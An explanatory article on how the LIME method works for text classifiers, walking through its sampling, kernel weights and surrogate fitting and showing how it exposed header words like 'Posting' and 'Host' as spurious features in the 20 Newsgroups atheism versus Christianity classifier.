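# Using LIME to find spurious words in text classifiers, with the Atheism and Christianity newsgroups as the example

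## Why is a high test score not enough to trust a text classifier?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method for finding which words in a document pushed a text classifier towards its answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, whose best-known example is a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier labelled 94% of its test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the technical lines at the top of a message and have nothing to do with either topic.

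### From text to numbers

A text classifier assigns a document a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability. For example, it might label an email as spam with a probability of 0.97. An engineer trains the classifier on documents with known labels rather than writing its rules by hand. The training algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible.

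The algorithms work on numbers, so the engineer first turns each document into a vector, a long list of numbers. The simplest method is the bag of words. The vector has one position for every distinct word in the training documents, and each position holds the number of times that word occurs in the document. The vector doesn't record word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give the same vector.

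Raw counts favour words like "the", which occur everywhere and say little about the topic. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying the count by a measure of rarity. In its plainest form, the value of word *t* in document *d* is

tf(*t*, *d*) × log(*N* / df(*t*))

where tf(*t*, *d*) is the number of times *t* occurs in *d*, *N* is the number of documents in the collection, and df(*t*) is the number of documents that contain *t*. Take a collection of 1,000 documents. A word that occurs in all of them gets log 1, which is zero. A word that occurs twice in this document and in only ten documents overall gets 2 × log 100, or about 9.2 with natural logarithms.

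Bag-of-words vectors are long and mostly zeros. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, gives an example in which 2,034 newsgroup posts produced a vocabulary of 34,118 terms, and the average post had non-zero values for only 159 of them. The terms include surnames, pieces of email addresses and the names of computers. A bag of words does not mark which words a person chose to make an argument and which the mail software added.

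Three kinds of classifier that can work on such vectors come up repeatedly in work on this collection. A random forest trains many decision trees on different random samples of the data and combines their votes. Each tree is a branching series of yes/no questions about the input. A support vector machine (SVM) places a boundary between two classes so that the gap to the nearest training examples on either side is as wide as possible. One common variant uses an "RBF kernel", which allows the boundary to curve. Naive Bayes estimates how common each word is in each class and combines the estimates as if words occurred independently. All three classifiers will use any word that helps separate the labels, whatever the reason it helps.

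### What a test score measures

A classifier could memorise its training documents, so engineers test it on documents it hasn't seen. They split the collection into a training set and a test set, train the classifier on the first, and measure its accuracy as the share of documents in the second that it labels correctly. Many people instead report an F-score, which combines how many of the documents given a label really belong to it with how many of the documents that belong to it got the label. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

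This procedure catches memorisation. It does not catch accidents that both parts of the collection have in common.

Suppose a shop trains a classifier on last year's email to separate complaints from everything else. Last year, most customers who complained used a form on the shop's website, which put the word "webform" in the first line of each message. Everyone else emailed the shop directly. The classifier can get most of the labels right by checking for "webform", without learning how unhappy customers write. The shop sets aside a fifth of the archive as a test set, but those emails came in by the same two routes, so the check works there too and the score is excellent. In January the shop moves all its correspondence to the form, and the classifier starts labeling every order and thank-you note as a complaint.

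"Webform" is a spurious word, meaning that it predicts the label in the collected data but has no connection to the task and would not predict the label elsewhere. The rule "if it contains 'webform', it is a complaint" is a shortcut, a decision rule built on spurious features that works on the collected data and fails when the data change. Adding more emails from the same archive to the test set would not have helped, because the shop would only have gotten a more precise estimate of the classifier's accuracy on emails like those in the archive.

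Data leakage occurs when the training and test data accidentally include a signal that will be missing once the classifier is in use. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a known case in which a patient's ID number correlated strongly with the label the model had to predict. They argue that such a problem is very hard to spot in the raw data, but much easier to spot if an explanation lists "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction. Dataset shift, as they call it, is a change in distribution between the documents used to train a classifier and those it is later used on. The shop had both problems, because the form leaked the label into the archive and the new routing in January changed the distribution.

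High test accuracy is good evidence that a classifier will do well on new documents collected from the same source in the same way. How well it does on other documents depends on which words it uses, and the score doesn't show which words those are.

### The 20 Newsgroups collection

The messages in the atheism and Christianity example come from Usenet, a discussion system older than the web, where users post to newsgroups devoted to particular topics. Researchers have used 20 Newsgroups, a sample of Usenet messages, as a standard test for text classifiers since the 1990s.

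The origin of the 20 Newsgroups collection is a little unclear. According to the official description, quoted in scikit-learn's *Working With Text Data*, Ken Lang gathered the messages, probably for a paper on filtering Usenet news, although that paper does not mention the collection. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University donated a copy to the University of California, Irvine in September 1999. According to the UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999), it holds 1,000 articles from each of 20 groups, and about 4% of the articles appeared in more than one group. The topics range from computer graphics and ice hockey to gun politics. Three groups deal with religion, namely alt.atheism, soc.religion.christian and talk.religion.misc.

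One common version sorts the posts by date, with the earlier 60% for training and the later 40% for testing. It omits cross-posted duplicates and five header lines that could identify the group, which TensorFlow's *newsgroup* lists as Xref, Newsgroups, Path, Followup-To and Date. In scikit-learn's *fetch_20newsgroups*, this version has 18,846 posts, 11,314 of them for training. The alt.atheism group has 480 training and 319 test posts, and soc.religion.christian has 599 and 398. A program that always answered "Christianity" would be right on about 56% of the test posts for the pair.

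This version of the dataset leaves out the most obvious clues to a post's newsgroup. Its split by date is also more demanding than a random one, since the test posts come from a later period. But most of the header remains, and people who post to a newsgroup one month tend to post there the next, so the header can still give away the newsgroup.

Scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* reproduces a complete post from a long argument about whether animals can act morally. The post opens with six header lines: From, Subject, Organization, Lines, Distribution and NNTP-Posting-Host. The last line identifies the computer the writer posted from (NNTP is the protocol that Usenet servers use to exchange messages). After a blank line comes a sentence of the form "In article such-and-such, so-and-so writes:", with the other person's caltech.edu email address. The writer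 then answers the earlier message piece by piece, with a mark at the start of each quoted line. Many posts also end with a signature block. One of the two posts in MohammadOthman's *20 Newsgroups Dataset*, a question about an electrical circuit, ends with a picture drawn in punctuation marks next to the writer's name and two email addresses.

That post also has no NNTP-Posting-Host line, while the other post on the same page does. The line is optional, so its presence can carry information. When software splits the text at hyphens, the line's name becomes "nntp", "posting" and "host", three ordinary entries in the bag of words.

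### What the scikit-learn developers already knew

This problem was known before LIME appeared. Three years earlier, the scikit-learn developers had added a "remove" option to their loading function that strips headers, signature blocks and quoted text from the posts. According to the message accompanying the change, *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, "nntp", "posting" and "host" are among the most informative features in many classifiers because the header line containing them occurs with different frequency in different groups. Such metadata would be "useless for identifying topics outside of this set of newsgroups in 1993". Signatures identify the person, and therefore the group, while quotations add other people's addresses and large amounts of text from the same newsgroup.

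The message is undated, but the change was made between versions 0.13 and 0.14 of scikit-learn. The loading function had no such option in version 0.13, according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.fetch_20newsgroups*. Buitinck (2013) was already revising the option's documentation on 22 July 2013, in *DOC 20news filtering with smaller set and MultinomialNB*, and version 0.14 was released on 7 August (scikit-learn, *Version 0.14*, 2013).

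Buitinck's revision preserves the text it replaced, which includes the ten top-ranked words for each of the 20 groups under a naive Bayes classifier. For 18 groups, the list includes "nntp", "posting" and "host". Of these words, the list for talk.religion.misc has only "posting", and the list for soc.religion.christian has none, though it does include "rutgers", the name of a university.

This ranking puts first the words that the model estimates to be most common in a group, but a word that is common in nearly every group does little to distinguish hockey from baseball. (Buitinck's stated reason for the revision was that this type of naive Bayes "has a hard time showing the good features".) However, if header words are common in almost every group but not in soc.religion.christian, they are excellent for distinguishing Christianity from almost any other group, including atheism.

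Buitinck replaced the example with a smaller one on four groups: atheism, miscellaneous religion, computer graphics and space. The new top ten words for alt.atheism included "god" and "atheists", but also "keith" and "livesey", the names of two regular posters, and "caltech" and "sgi", the places they posted from. The developers concluded from lists like these that "the classifiers barely have to identify topics from text at all".

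They also measured how much the metadata was worth. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on the full posts and tested it on full posts, then tested the same classifier on stripped posts, and finally trained and tested on stripped posts. The documentation has carried three sets of F-scores over the years:

| Documentation | Groups | Full posts throughout | Stripped test posts | Stripped training and test posts |
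|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 22 July 2013 | all 20 | 0.781 | 0.518 | 0.569 |
| After Buitinck's revision | 4 | 0.883 | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| Later correction | 4 | 0.882 | 0.773 | 0.770 |

Removing the headers, signatures and quotations cut the classifier's score on all 20 groups by a third. In the second row, the last run mistakenly used a different type of naive Bayes from the first two, so its score of 0.732 can't be compared with theirs. A later edition of *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* used the same type throughout, and its last two scores are almost equal. If the drop had come only from training on full posts and testing on stripped ones, retraining on stripped posts should have raised the score again. It made almost no difference, which suggests that this classifier can get only about 0.77 from the remaining text, and that the other 0.11 came from the headers, signatures and quotations.

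Some of that 0.11 likely comes from legitimate clues. The header includes the subject line, and "Re: Morality?" is a fair clue to what a post is about. Quoted passages are often on topic too. The scores give a rough idea of the effect's size, and only the first row includes soc.religion.christian, as one of 20 groups.

The filter is crude. The loader's source file, Grisel's *twenty_newsgroups.py* (2011, with later additions), treats everything before the first blank line as the header and identifies quotations by patterns such as "writes:" or a ">" at the start of a line. Header removal follows an exact standard, but the developers concede in scikit-learn's reference page that the other two filters "are not always correct". For that reason the option is still off by default, so anyone who loads the collection without reading the documentation gets the headers. Hugging Face, a site for sharing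 datasets and models, hosts a copy with all three kinds of text already removed.

With the filter on, the current scikit-learn example reports test accuracies between 0.70 and 0.78 for eight classifiers on the same four groups. A random forest has the lowest accuracy, at 0.70, and a linear SVM gets 0.752. The top words for atheism also change. Before filtering, the five strongest for a linear classifier were "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". After filtering, they are "don" (from "don't"), "people", "say", "religion" and "post". The names are gone, but only "religion" has an obvious connection to atheism.

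The developers could print these lists because naive Bayes and linear classifiers store one number per word for each class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained an SVM with an RBF kernel on the atheism and Christianity posts. Its curved boundary depends on combinations of words, so it has no such list to print.

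## How does LIME explain the classification of one document?

To explain the classification of one document, LIME makes thousands of copies of it, deletes a different random set of words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. If the probability of "atheism" tends to be lower in copies without "Posting", the classifier uses that word, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. LIME then fits a small linear model to the results and shows the model's coefficients to the user as a bar chart of words.

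LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The explanation is local because it covers only the classifier's behaviour around one document. It is interpretable because it is a short list of words, even if the classifier works on numbers that nobody could read. The method is model-agnostic because it doesn't use the classifier's internal workings. According to the README for Ribeiro's open-source Python package, also called LIME, it needs only a function that takes in raw text and returns a probability for each class.

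### Presence vectors and perturbed documents

LIME first lists the distinct words in the document. It can then describe any copy with some words deleted by a presence vector, which has one position for each distinct word, with a 1 if the copy still contains the word and a 0 if LIME has deleted it. The presence vector of the original document is all ones. This vector is separate from the classifier's input. An SVM might receive a TF-IDF vector with tens of thousands of positions, while the presence vector of a post with 100 distinct words has 100.

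When LIME deletes a word, it deletes every occurrence. If "God" appears ten times in a post, removing all ten counts as one deletion. LIME's documentation describes an alternative setting, for classifiers that use word order, that replaces each occurrence separately with a dummy word. The default makes more sense for a bag-of-words classifier.

LIME can delete "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host" one at a time. It doesn't convert words to lower case, so it treats "Posting" in the header and "posting" in a sentence as different words, even if the classifier converts both to lower case.

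The University of Washington's *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016, uses the sentence "I hate this movie" as its example. The table shows the original sentence and the four shortened copies that the post lists. The probabilities and the film-review classifier they come from are invented.

| Text | I | hate | this | movie | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I hate this movie | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
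| I hate movie | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| I this movie | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| I movie | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| I hate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |

The last column equals 0.40, plus 0.46 if "hate" is present, 0.01 if "this" is present and 0.03 if "movie" is present. This formula is a surrogate model, a small linear model that approximates the classifier near one document. The LIME weight of "hate" is 0.46. Such a formula rarely fits a real classifier exactly, so most of the method described below is for finding the best approximation.

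LIME could try all 16 presence vectors for a four-word document, but a hundred words allow more than 10³⁰, so it has to sample. For each perturbed copy, the code first draws the number of words to delete, with every number from one up to the whole document equally likely. It then picks that many words at random and deletes them. By default, LIME uses 5,000 texts, made up of the original and 4,999 perturbed copies.

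For a document with 100 distinct words, this scheme removes about 50 of them from the average copy and leaves roughly one copy in a hundred blank. Any given word survives in just under half of the copies, and any two given words survive together in about a third. Independent coin flips would keep both words in only a quarter of the copies. The share is higher here because some copies lose very few words and keep almost every pair.

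Another third of the copies contain exactly one of the two words, and these are the copies that help tell the words apart. In real newsgroup posts, "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host" nearly always appear together, so counting words in the collection can't show which of the three the classifier relies on, whereas LIME's copies separate them.

### Classifier outputs

LIME passes each copy to the classifier as ordinary text. The classifier converts the text into its own vector format, as it would with any new document, and returns a probability for each class. LIME stores the probability of the class it is explaining. It uses the probability rather than the predicted label because a deletion that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.70 would leave the label unchanged, so LIME would miss the effect.

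With more than two classes, LIME fits a separate surrogate for each. Two classes need only one surrogate because their probabilities add up to one, so any word that raises the probability of "atheism" by 0.1 lowers that of "Christianity" by 0.1. The chart can show positive weights for words that favor one class and negative weights for words that favor the other.

The running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the classifier, not on the size of the training set. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop.

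### Proximity weights

A copy with three words missing is better evidence about the original document than a copy with three words left. LIME therefore gives each copy a proximity weight between 0 and 1, which controls how much the copy counts when LIME fits the surrogate. In the 2016 paper the formula is

πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

where *x* is the original document, *z* is the copy, *D* is a distance between them, and σ (sigma) is the width, which sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A function of this kind is a kernel. For text, the paper suggests cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

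The code calculates this distance between presence vectors, and there it takes a simple form. Suppose the document has *m* distinct words and the copy is missing *s* of them. Then

*D* = 1 − √(1 − *s*/*m*)

A copy's nearness to the original document depends only on the fraction of words missing from it. A copy without "the" and "of" is as near to the original as a copy without "God" and "atheists". Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point this out as an important property of the method in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*.

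The released code differs from the paper's formula in two small ways. It multiplies the distance by 100, and it takes the square root of the exponential, which puts a 2 in the denominator. The default width is 25. Together these give

weight = exp(−(100 × *D*)² / (2 × 25²)) = exp(−8 × *D*²)

If a copy of a document is missing 50 of its 100 distinct words, its distance from the original is 1 − √0.5, or 0.293. The square of the distance is 0.086, eight times that is 0.686, and the copy's weight is exp(−0.686), or 0.50. The same steps give the other rows below. The last column uses a narrower kernel.

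| Words missing out of 100 | Cosine distance | Weight at width 25 (default) | Weight at width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

LIME's default weighting is therefore only loosely local. A copy of the post with half its distinct words removed still counts half as much as a nearly complete one. For a post with 100 distinct words, the copies are missing about 30 words on average when weighted by proximity, and copies missing more than half of the words supply about a sixth of the total weight. The same holds for longer documents because the weight depends only on the fraction of words removed. In a post with 1,000 distinct words, a copy without 500 of them also gets a weight of 0.50.

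A word's LIME weight is roughly its average effect on the predicted probability across many fragments of the document, with fuller fragments counting more. It can differ greatly from the drop in probability that would follow from deleting only that word from the complete document, although for some classifiers the two are the same.

### The objective

With the copies, outputs and proximity weights in hand, LIME looks for the surrogate that best balances accuracy against simplicity. Ribeiro and colleagues write this as

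ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

Here ξ(*x*) (xi of *x*) is the explanation of document *x*. *G* is the set of candidate surrogates, and *g* is one of them. The classifier is *f*. The loss *L* measures how badly *g* approximates *f* near the document, and Ω(*g*) (omega) measures how complicated *g* is.

The formula is deliberately general, and *G* could contain small decision trees, for example. For text, the paper uses linear models. A linear surrogate multiplies each position of the presence vector *z*′ by a weight and adds up the results, *g*(*z*′) = *w* · *z*′. The code also adds an intercept, a constant like the 0.40 in the film example. The loss is the weighted squared error,

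*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

where the sum runs over all the copies. For each copy, LIME takes the gap between the classifier's probability and the surrogate's estimate, squares it, and multiplies by the proximity weight. If the surrogate is off by 0.1 on a copy that is missing 10 words out of 100, this adds 0.0098 to the loss. The same error on a copy that is missing 90 words adds 0.0002. The surrogate can be badly wrong about near-empty copies at almost no cost.

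The complexity term, Ω(*g*), puts a hard limit on how many words the surrogate can use. It is zero if at most *K* words have non-zero weights, and infinite otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues set this limit because readers can't take in an explanation with hundreds of contributing words, even if every weight is correct.

### Choosing the words and fitting the weights

Finding the best *K* words exactly would mean comparing every possible set, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words out of 100. LIME instead picks *K* promising words first and then fits weights for those words alone.

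For the first stage, the 2016 paper uses Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Under a heavy penalty, every weight is zero. As the penalty falls, words enter the model, usually the most useful ones first, and LIME selects the words in the model when their number reaches the limit of *K*. It then discards the Lasso weights, which the penalty has shrunk, and fits new ones by ordinary least squares. The paper calls this procedure K-Lasso. In a shorter demonstration paper the same year, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed for "forward selection or some other method" instead of Lasso.

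The package still offers Lasso, but by default it does something else, and what it does depends on *K*:

- For explanations of up to six words, it uses forward selection. It tries each word on its own, keeps the one that gives the best fit, then tries every remaining word alongside it, and continues until it has *K* words.
- For longer explanations, it fits one linear model to all the words at once and keeps the *K* words with the largest weights, positive or negative.

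The default explanation length is ten words, so most users get the second procedure without choosing it. Asking for seven words instead of six changes the selection procedure as well as the length, so the six-word explanation may differ from the first six words of the seven-word one.

In the second stage, the code uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on the squared weights. The penalty shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau argue that the penalty hardly matters at the default settings, because the squared errors come from 5,000 copies while the penalty involves at most a few dozen words. It could matter with a very narrow kernel, because nearly all the copies then have tiny proximity weights and the weighted errors are no longer much larger than the penalty.

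The result is a list of words and their weights, sorted by the size of the weight. The README's rule is to apply the weights to the predicted probability. In the film example, the classifier gives "I hate this movie" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and "hate" has a weight of 0.46, so without "hate" the probability should be about 0.44. The table shows exactly 0.44 because the imaginary classifier is linear.

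The code also returns two numbers that help to judge the fit. One is the surrogate's estimate for the original document, which the user can compare with the classifier's actual probability. The other is R², which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs perfectly and 0 if it does no better than a constant. A low R² is a good reason to distrust the weights, but a high R² means only that the surrogate matches the classifier on the copies LIME made. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the fit because there may be no faithful linear explanation when a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the document.

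### The 2016 paper and the released code

The LIME package differs from the method in the paper, although people often cite the paper and run the package as if the two were identical. The differences are mostly harmless, but anyone trying to reproduce a published explanation needs to know about them.

| Step | 2016 paper | Released text code, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 5,000 for the timing, 15,000 in the experiments with simulated users | 5,000, including the original |
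| Distance | Cosine distance suggested for text | Cosine distance between presence vectors, times 100 |
| Kernel | exp(−*D*²/σ²) | exp(−*D*²/(2 × 25²)) |
| Width | Tuned by cross-validation in the simulated experiments | 25 for every document and classifier |
| Words in the explanation | 6 or 10 in the text experiments | 10 |
| Choice of words | Lasso | Forward selection up to 6 words, largest weights above that |
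| Final fit | Least squares | Ridge regression with penalty 1 |

The width is probably the most important setting in the table. For their simulated experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues tuned LIME's settings on held-out data. The package instead uses a default width of 25 for every classifier, which is a σ of about 0.35 in the paper's notation.

### What LIME returns for simple models

Mardaoui and Garreau checked mathematically whether this procedure gives sensible answers by applying it to models so simple that the right answer is obvious. They analyzed the default text code as it stood in October 2020, but left out the selection of *K* words, so every word in the document gets a weight in their analysis.

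Their starting point is that LIME's weights are random, because the deletions are random, but settle down as the number of copies grows. The values they settle on depend only on the classifier, the document and the settings. Mardaoui and Garreau derive an exact formula for these values. It is long, but for a very wide kernel and a long document it reduces to something readable:

weight of a word ≈ 3 × (average output when that word is present − typical average output when some other word is present)

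If a model outputs 1 for texts that contain "Posting" and 0 for all others, its average output is 1 among the copies that contain "Posting". About two thirds of the copies that contain some other word, such as "God", also contain "Posting", so the average output for those copies is 2/3. The weight of "Posting" is therefore 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and the weight of "God" is 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0.

This is the desired answer, and in this case it holds at any kernel width because the model is itself a linear function of the presence vector, so the surrogate can match it exactly.

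LIME's explanations are also additive. If the outputs of two models *f* and *g* are added together, LIME's weights for the sum are the weights for *f* plus the weights for *g*. This is useful for random forests, which average the outputs of many trees. If 100 of 500 trees only check for "Posting" and the other 400 ignore the header, "Posting" gets a weight of about 100/500, or 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau found that additivity held for two random forests, apart from noise from the random deletions. It can fail when LIME chooses only *K* words, since LIME may choose different words for the sum than for the individual models.

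Addition makes it possible to work out the weights for more complicated rules. One model in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". At the default width, the formula gives "food" a weight of roughly 0.6 and the other two words roughly 0.2 each. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a review with 35 distinct words, and the results clustered around these predictions, with weights near zero for the words the rule ignores.

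The same formula shows that a word's LIME weight can differ greatly from the effect of deleting only that word. For example, one classifier might output 1, for "atheism", only if "NNTP" and "Posting" are both present, while another might output 1 if either is present. For a long post containing both words, the default settings give each word a weight of about 0.63 for the first classifier and about 0.37 for the second. Deleting only "Posting" from the full post would change the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 and leave the second's unchanged.

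LIME does not clearly distinguish the two cases because it averages over copies of the document, some with the other word and some without it. This is an advantage with the second classifier, because someone who tested it by deleting one word at a time would conclude that neither header word mattered, while LIME would report both.

For linear models the result is a rule of thumb. Suppose the classifier's output is a sum over words of a coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value. Then

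LIME weight ≈ 1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF value in this document

A word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.15 would get a weight of about 0.41. The weight depends on both numbers because even a word with a large coefficient contributes little to a document where its TF-IDF value is low.

The 1.36 arises because deleting some words raises the TF-IDF values of the rest. LIME's analysis assumes the common version of TF-IDF, which has this effect because it rescales every document's vector to length 1. In copies that keep a given word, its value is on average about 1.22 times the original. In copies that also keep a second given word, more of the text remains on average, so the factor is about 1.15. The formula above then gives 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15, or about 1.36, where the 2 is 3 times the two-thirds chance that the word is present.

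This multiplier is nearly the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes LIME weights somewhat overstate the contributions in the original document, even for the simplest classifiers. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel, a document in which no single word dominates, and a classifier whose output is the sum itself. It matched the experiments well at the default width and less well at width 5. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, so the rule fits it only where the curve is nearly straight.

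Earlier work had shown that the version of LIME for tabular data gives a weight of exactly zero to any feature the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this for text. In their examples, words the model ignores get weights close to zero, so a small weight is weak evidence that the classifier uses the word at all.

### Sample size and kernel width

All of this describes the values that the weights approach with enough copies. The theorem behind the analysis also states how many copies are enough. If the classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the number *n* must be at least

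2⁹ × 70⁴ × *m*⁹ × exp(10/ν²) × log(8*m*/η) / ε²

where *m* is again the number of distinct words, ν (nu) is the kernel width divided by 100, ε (epsilon) is the largest acceptable error in the weights taken together, and η (eta) is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For a document of 100 distinct words at the default width, an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability would require about 4 × 10¹⁰⁰ copies. LIME makes 5,000.

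The figure is absurdly high because of the proof more than because of LIME. The theorem covers every possible classifier with bounded outputs, and Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that some steps in its proof are far from tight. In their experiments, the weights varied wildly from run to run with 50 copies. With 5,000, they were close to the predicted values for reviews of around 30 distinct words, and with 8,000 they were closer still. So the default seems adequate for short texts and simple models, but there is no usable guarantee for a long newsgroup post and an SVM with a curved boundary. Running LIME several times on the same document, with different random deletions, is an easy way to see how much the weights vary.

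However many copies LIME makes, the weights depend on the kernel width, and changing the width can reverse a weight's sign. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" has a negative weight at a width of about 10 and a positive weight at widths above 20. With the same software, classifier and document, a user would see "came" as evidence for the prediction at the default width of 25 but as evidence against it at a width of about 10.

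The weights in the kernel table may explain how this can happen. At width 10, a copy missing half of its words has a weight of 0.01, so the surrogate describes how the classifier treats nearly complete texts. At width 25, the same copy has a weight of 0.50, so fragments strongly influence the surrogate. A word can push a classifier one way in a full review and the other way in a fragment that lacks the word's context. Both signs are correct, since each is an average over a different set of texts.

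Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they write that the default "does not seem satisfactory in many respects". The developers of ELI5, a Python library with its own implementation of LIME, also warn that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

Changing the width doesn't change the sign of every word's weight. When Mardaoui and Garreau used LIME to explain the rule about "food" at widths of 5 and 35, the weights changed slightly and the order of the words stayed the same. Explanations of a classifier that relies heavily on one header word should be similarly stable, because the word has much the same effect in a full post as in a fragment. Words with small weights, or with effects that depend on neighbouring words, are more likely to change sign. Anyone basing an argument on a particular word can rerun LIME at two or three widths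 to check that its sign and approximate rank stay the same.

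## What did LIME reveal about the Atheism and Christianity classifier?

The atheism and Christianity example has two versions, each with a different classifier. The 2016 paper explains the SVM with 94% test accuracy, while a tutorial for the LIME package explains a random forest of 500 trees that scored about 0.92. LIME found that both classifiers used header words to make predictions.

Ribeiro and colleagues show LIME's explanation of the SVM's prediction for one post as a bar chart beside the text. They single out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", the last of which opens the subject line of a reply. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) later rebuilt this case with 1,079 training posts, 717 test posts and a vocabulary of 19,666 words, so many religious words were available to the SVM.

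The tutorial's 0.92 is an F-score for the Christianity class, not an accuracy. This F-score equals 2*c* / (2*c* + *e*), where *c* is the number of Christian posts classified correctly and *e* is the total number of errors. The tutorial prints the score as 0.920930, which is possible only if the forest labelled 2 of the 398 Christian test posts as atheism and 66 of the 319 atheist test posts as Christianity. Its accuracy was therefore 649 out of 717, or 90.5%.

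The forest mislabels about a fifth of the atheist posts as Christian but almost never mislabels a Christian post as atheist. The word counts below may explain the difference.

### Document 83

The tutorial's example is document 83 of the test set, an arbitrarily chosen post from alt.atheism. The forest labels it correctly but without much confidence, with probabilities of 0.586 for atheism and 0.414 for Christianity. LIME's six-word explanation is as follows.

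| Word | LIME weight | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | −0.157 | NNTP-Posting-Host line |
| Host | −0.132 | NNTP-Posting-Host line |
| NNTP | −0.097 | NNTP-Posting-Host line |
| edu | −0.051 | University internet addresses |
| have | −0.011 | Ordinary English |
| There | −0.010 | Ordinary English |

With two classes, the package explains the second one by default, which here is Christianity. A negative weight therefore counts against Christianity and in favour of atheism. The weight of −0.157 for "Posting" means that the word's presence lowers the probability of Christianity by roughly 0.16 across LIME's copies of the post.

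All six words push the prediction towards atheism, and none of them is about religion. The weights of the three words from the NNTP-Posting-Host line add up to −0.387, or 84% of the total. The weights of "Have" and "There" are so small that they may be noise. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an article version of the example, says the forest classifies such a post correctly "but for the wrong reasons".

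Words from one header line make up half of the explanation because of how random forests work. Each split in a tree uses a word chosen from a random subset of the vocabulary. Some subsets include "Posting" and others include "Host" or "NNTP". Any of the three can help separate the classes, so the forest relies on all of them. The weight of "Posting" alone therefore understates how much the forest relies on the whole line.

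Salesforce's *LIME for text classification* reproduces the finding with other software and a newly trained classifier. For the same document, the first four words it lists are "Host", "NNTP", "Posting" and "edu". Its ten-word list also includes "Organization", "Lines" and "Subject", which are the names of other header lines.

Other methods find similar words. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained a neural network on the same two groups, also with 94% accuracy. They explained its predictions with LIME and with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input. In the post they show, the two methods largely agree on the words and their signs, and both connect "edu" with atheism and "13" with Christianity. Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018), in *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning*, combined the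 explanations of many posts into one decision tree. For a 500-tree random forest with 92% accuracy, the most important words were "Posting", "Rutgers" and "com".

The classifiers also use words related to religion, and the mix of sensible and arbitrary words varies from post to post. In the Salesforce run, the classifier labels the next document as Christian, and the ten words in its explanation include "Christians" and "sin" along with "of", "the" and "writes". Ross and colleagues' neural network associated "church" and "service" with Christianity.

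### Why "Posting" predicts atheism

LIME shows that a classifier uses a word, but finding out why it learned to use that word requires counting how often the word appears in each class of the training data. According to the University of Washington post, "Posting" appears in 21.6% of the training posts, and only two of those are Christian. That percentage equals 233 of the 1,079 posts, and the rest of the table is calculated from these counts and the class sizes.

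| Training posts | Atheism | Christianity |
|---|---|---|
| With "Posting" | 231 | 2 |
| Without "Posting" | 249 | 597 |
| Total | 480 | 599 |

Suppose a classifier used only the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion, and labeled a post "atheism" if it contained the word and "Christianity" if it didn't. It would get 231 atheist and 597 Christian posts right, which is 828 out of 1,079, or 76.7%. That is 21 percentage points more than the 55.5% it would get by always choosing "Christianity".

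The rule works almost as well on the test set, which is why the test score didn't reveal the problem. "Posting" appears in almost 20% of the test posts, again only twice under Christianity, so the rule is about 75% accurate there.

The absence of "Posting" also helps predict a post's class. While 99% of posts with the word are atheist (231 of 233), 71% of posts without it are Christian (597 of 846), compared with 55.5% of all posts. The second effect is much weaker, but it applies to nearly four fifths of the posts. It is also consistent with the forest's lopsided errors, since a missing header line makes an atheist post look more Christian. LIME can't list the missing word as a reason for calling a post Christian, because it only deletes words that the post contains.

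The forest uses more than this rule. It classified 253 atheist test posts correctly, but only about 140 atheist test posts contain "Posting", so it must have relied on other words for at least 110 or so. Some of those words were probably spurious too.

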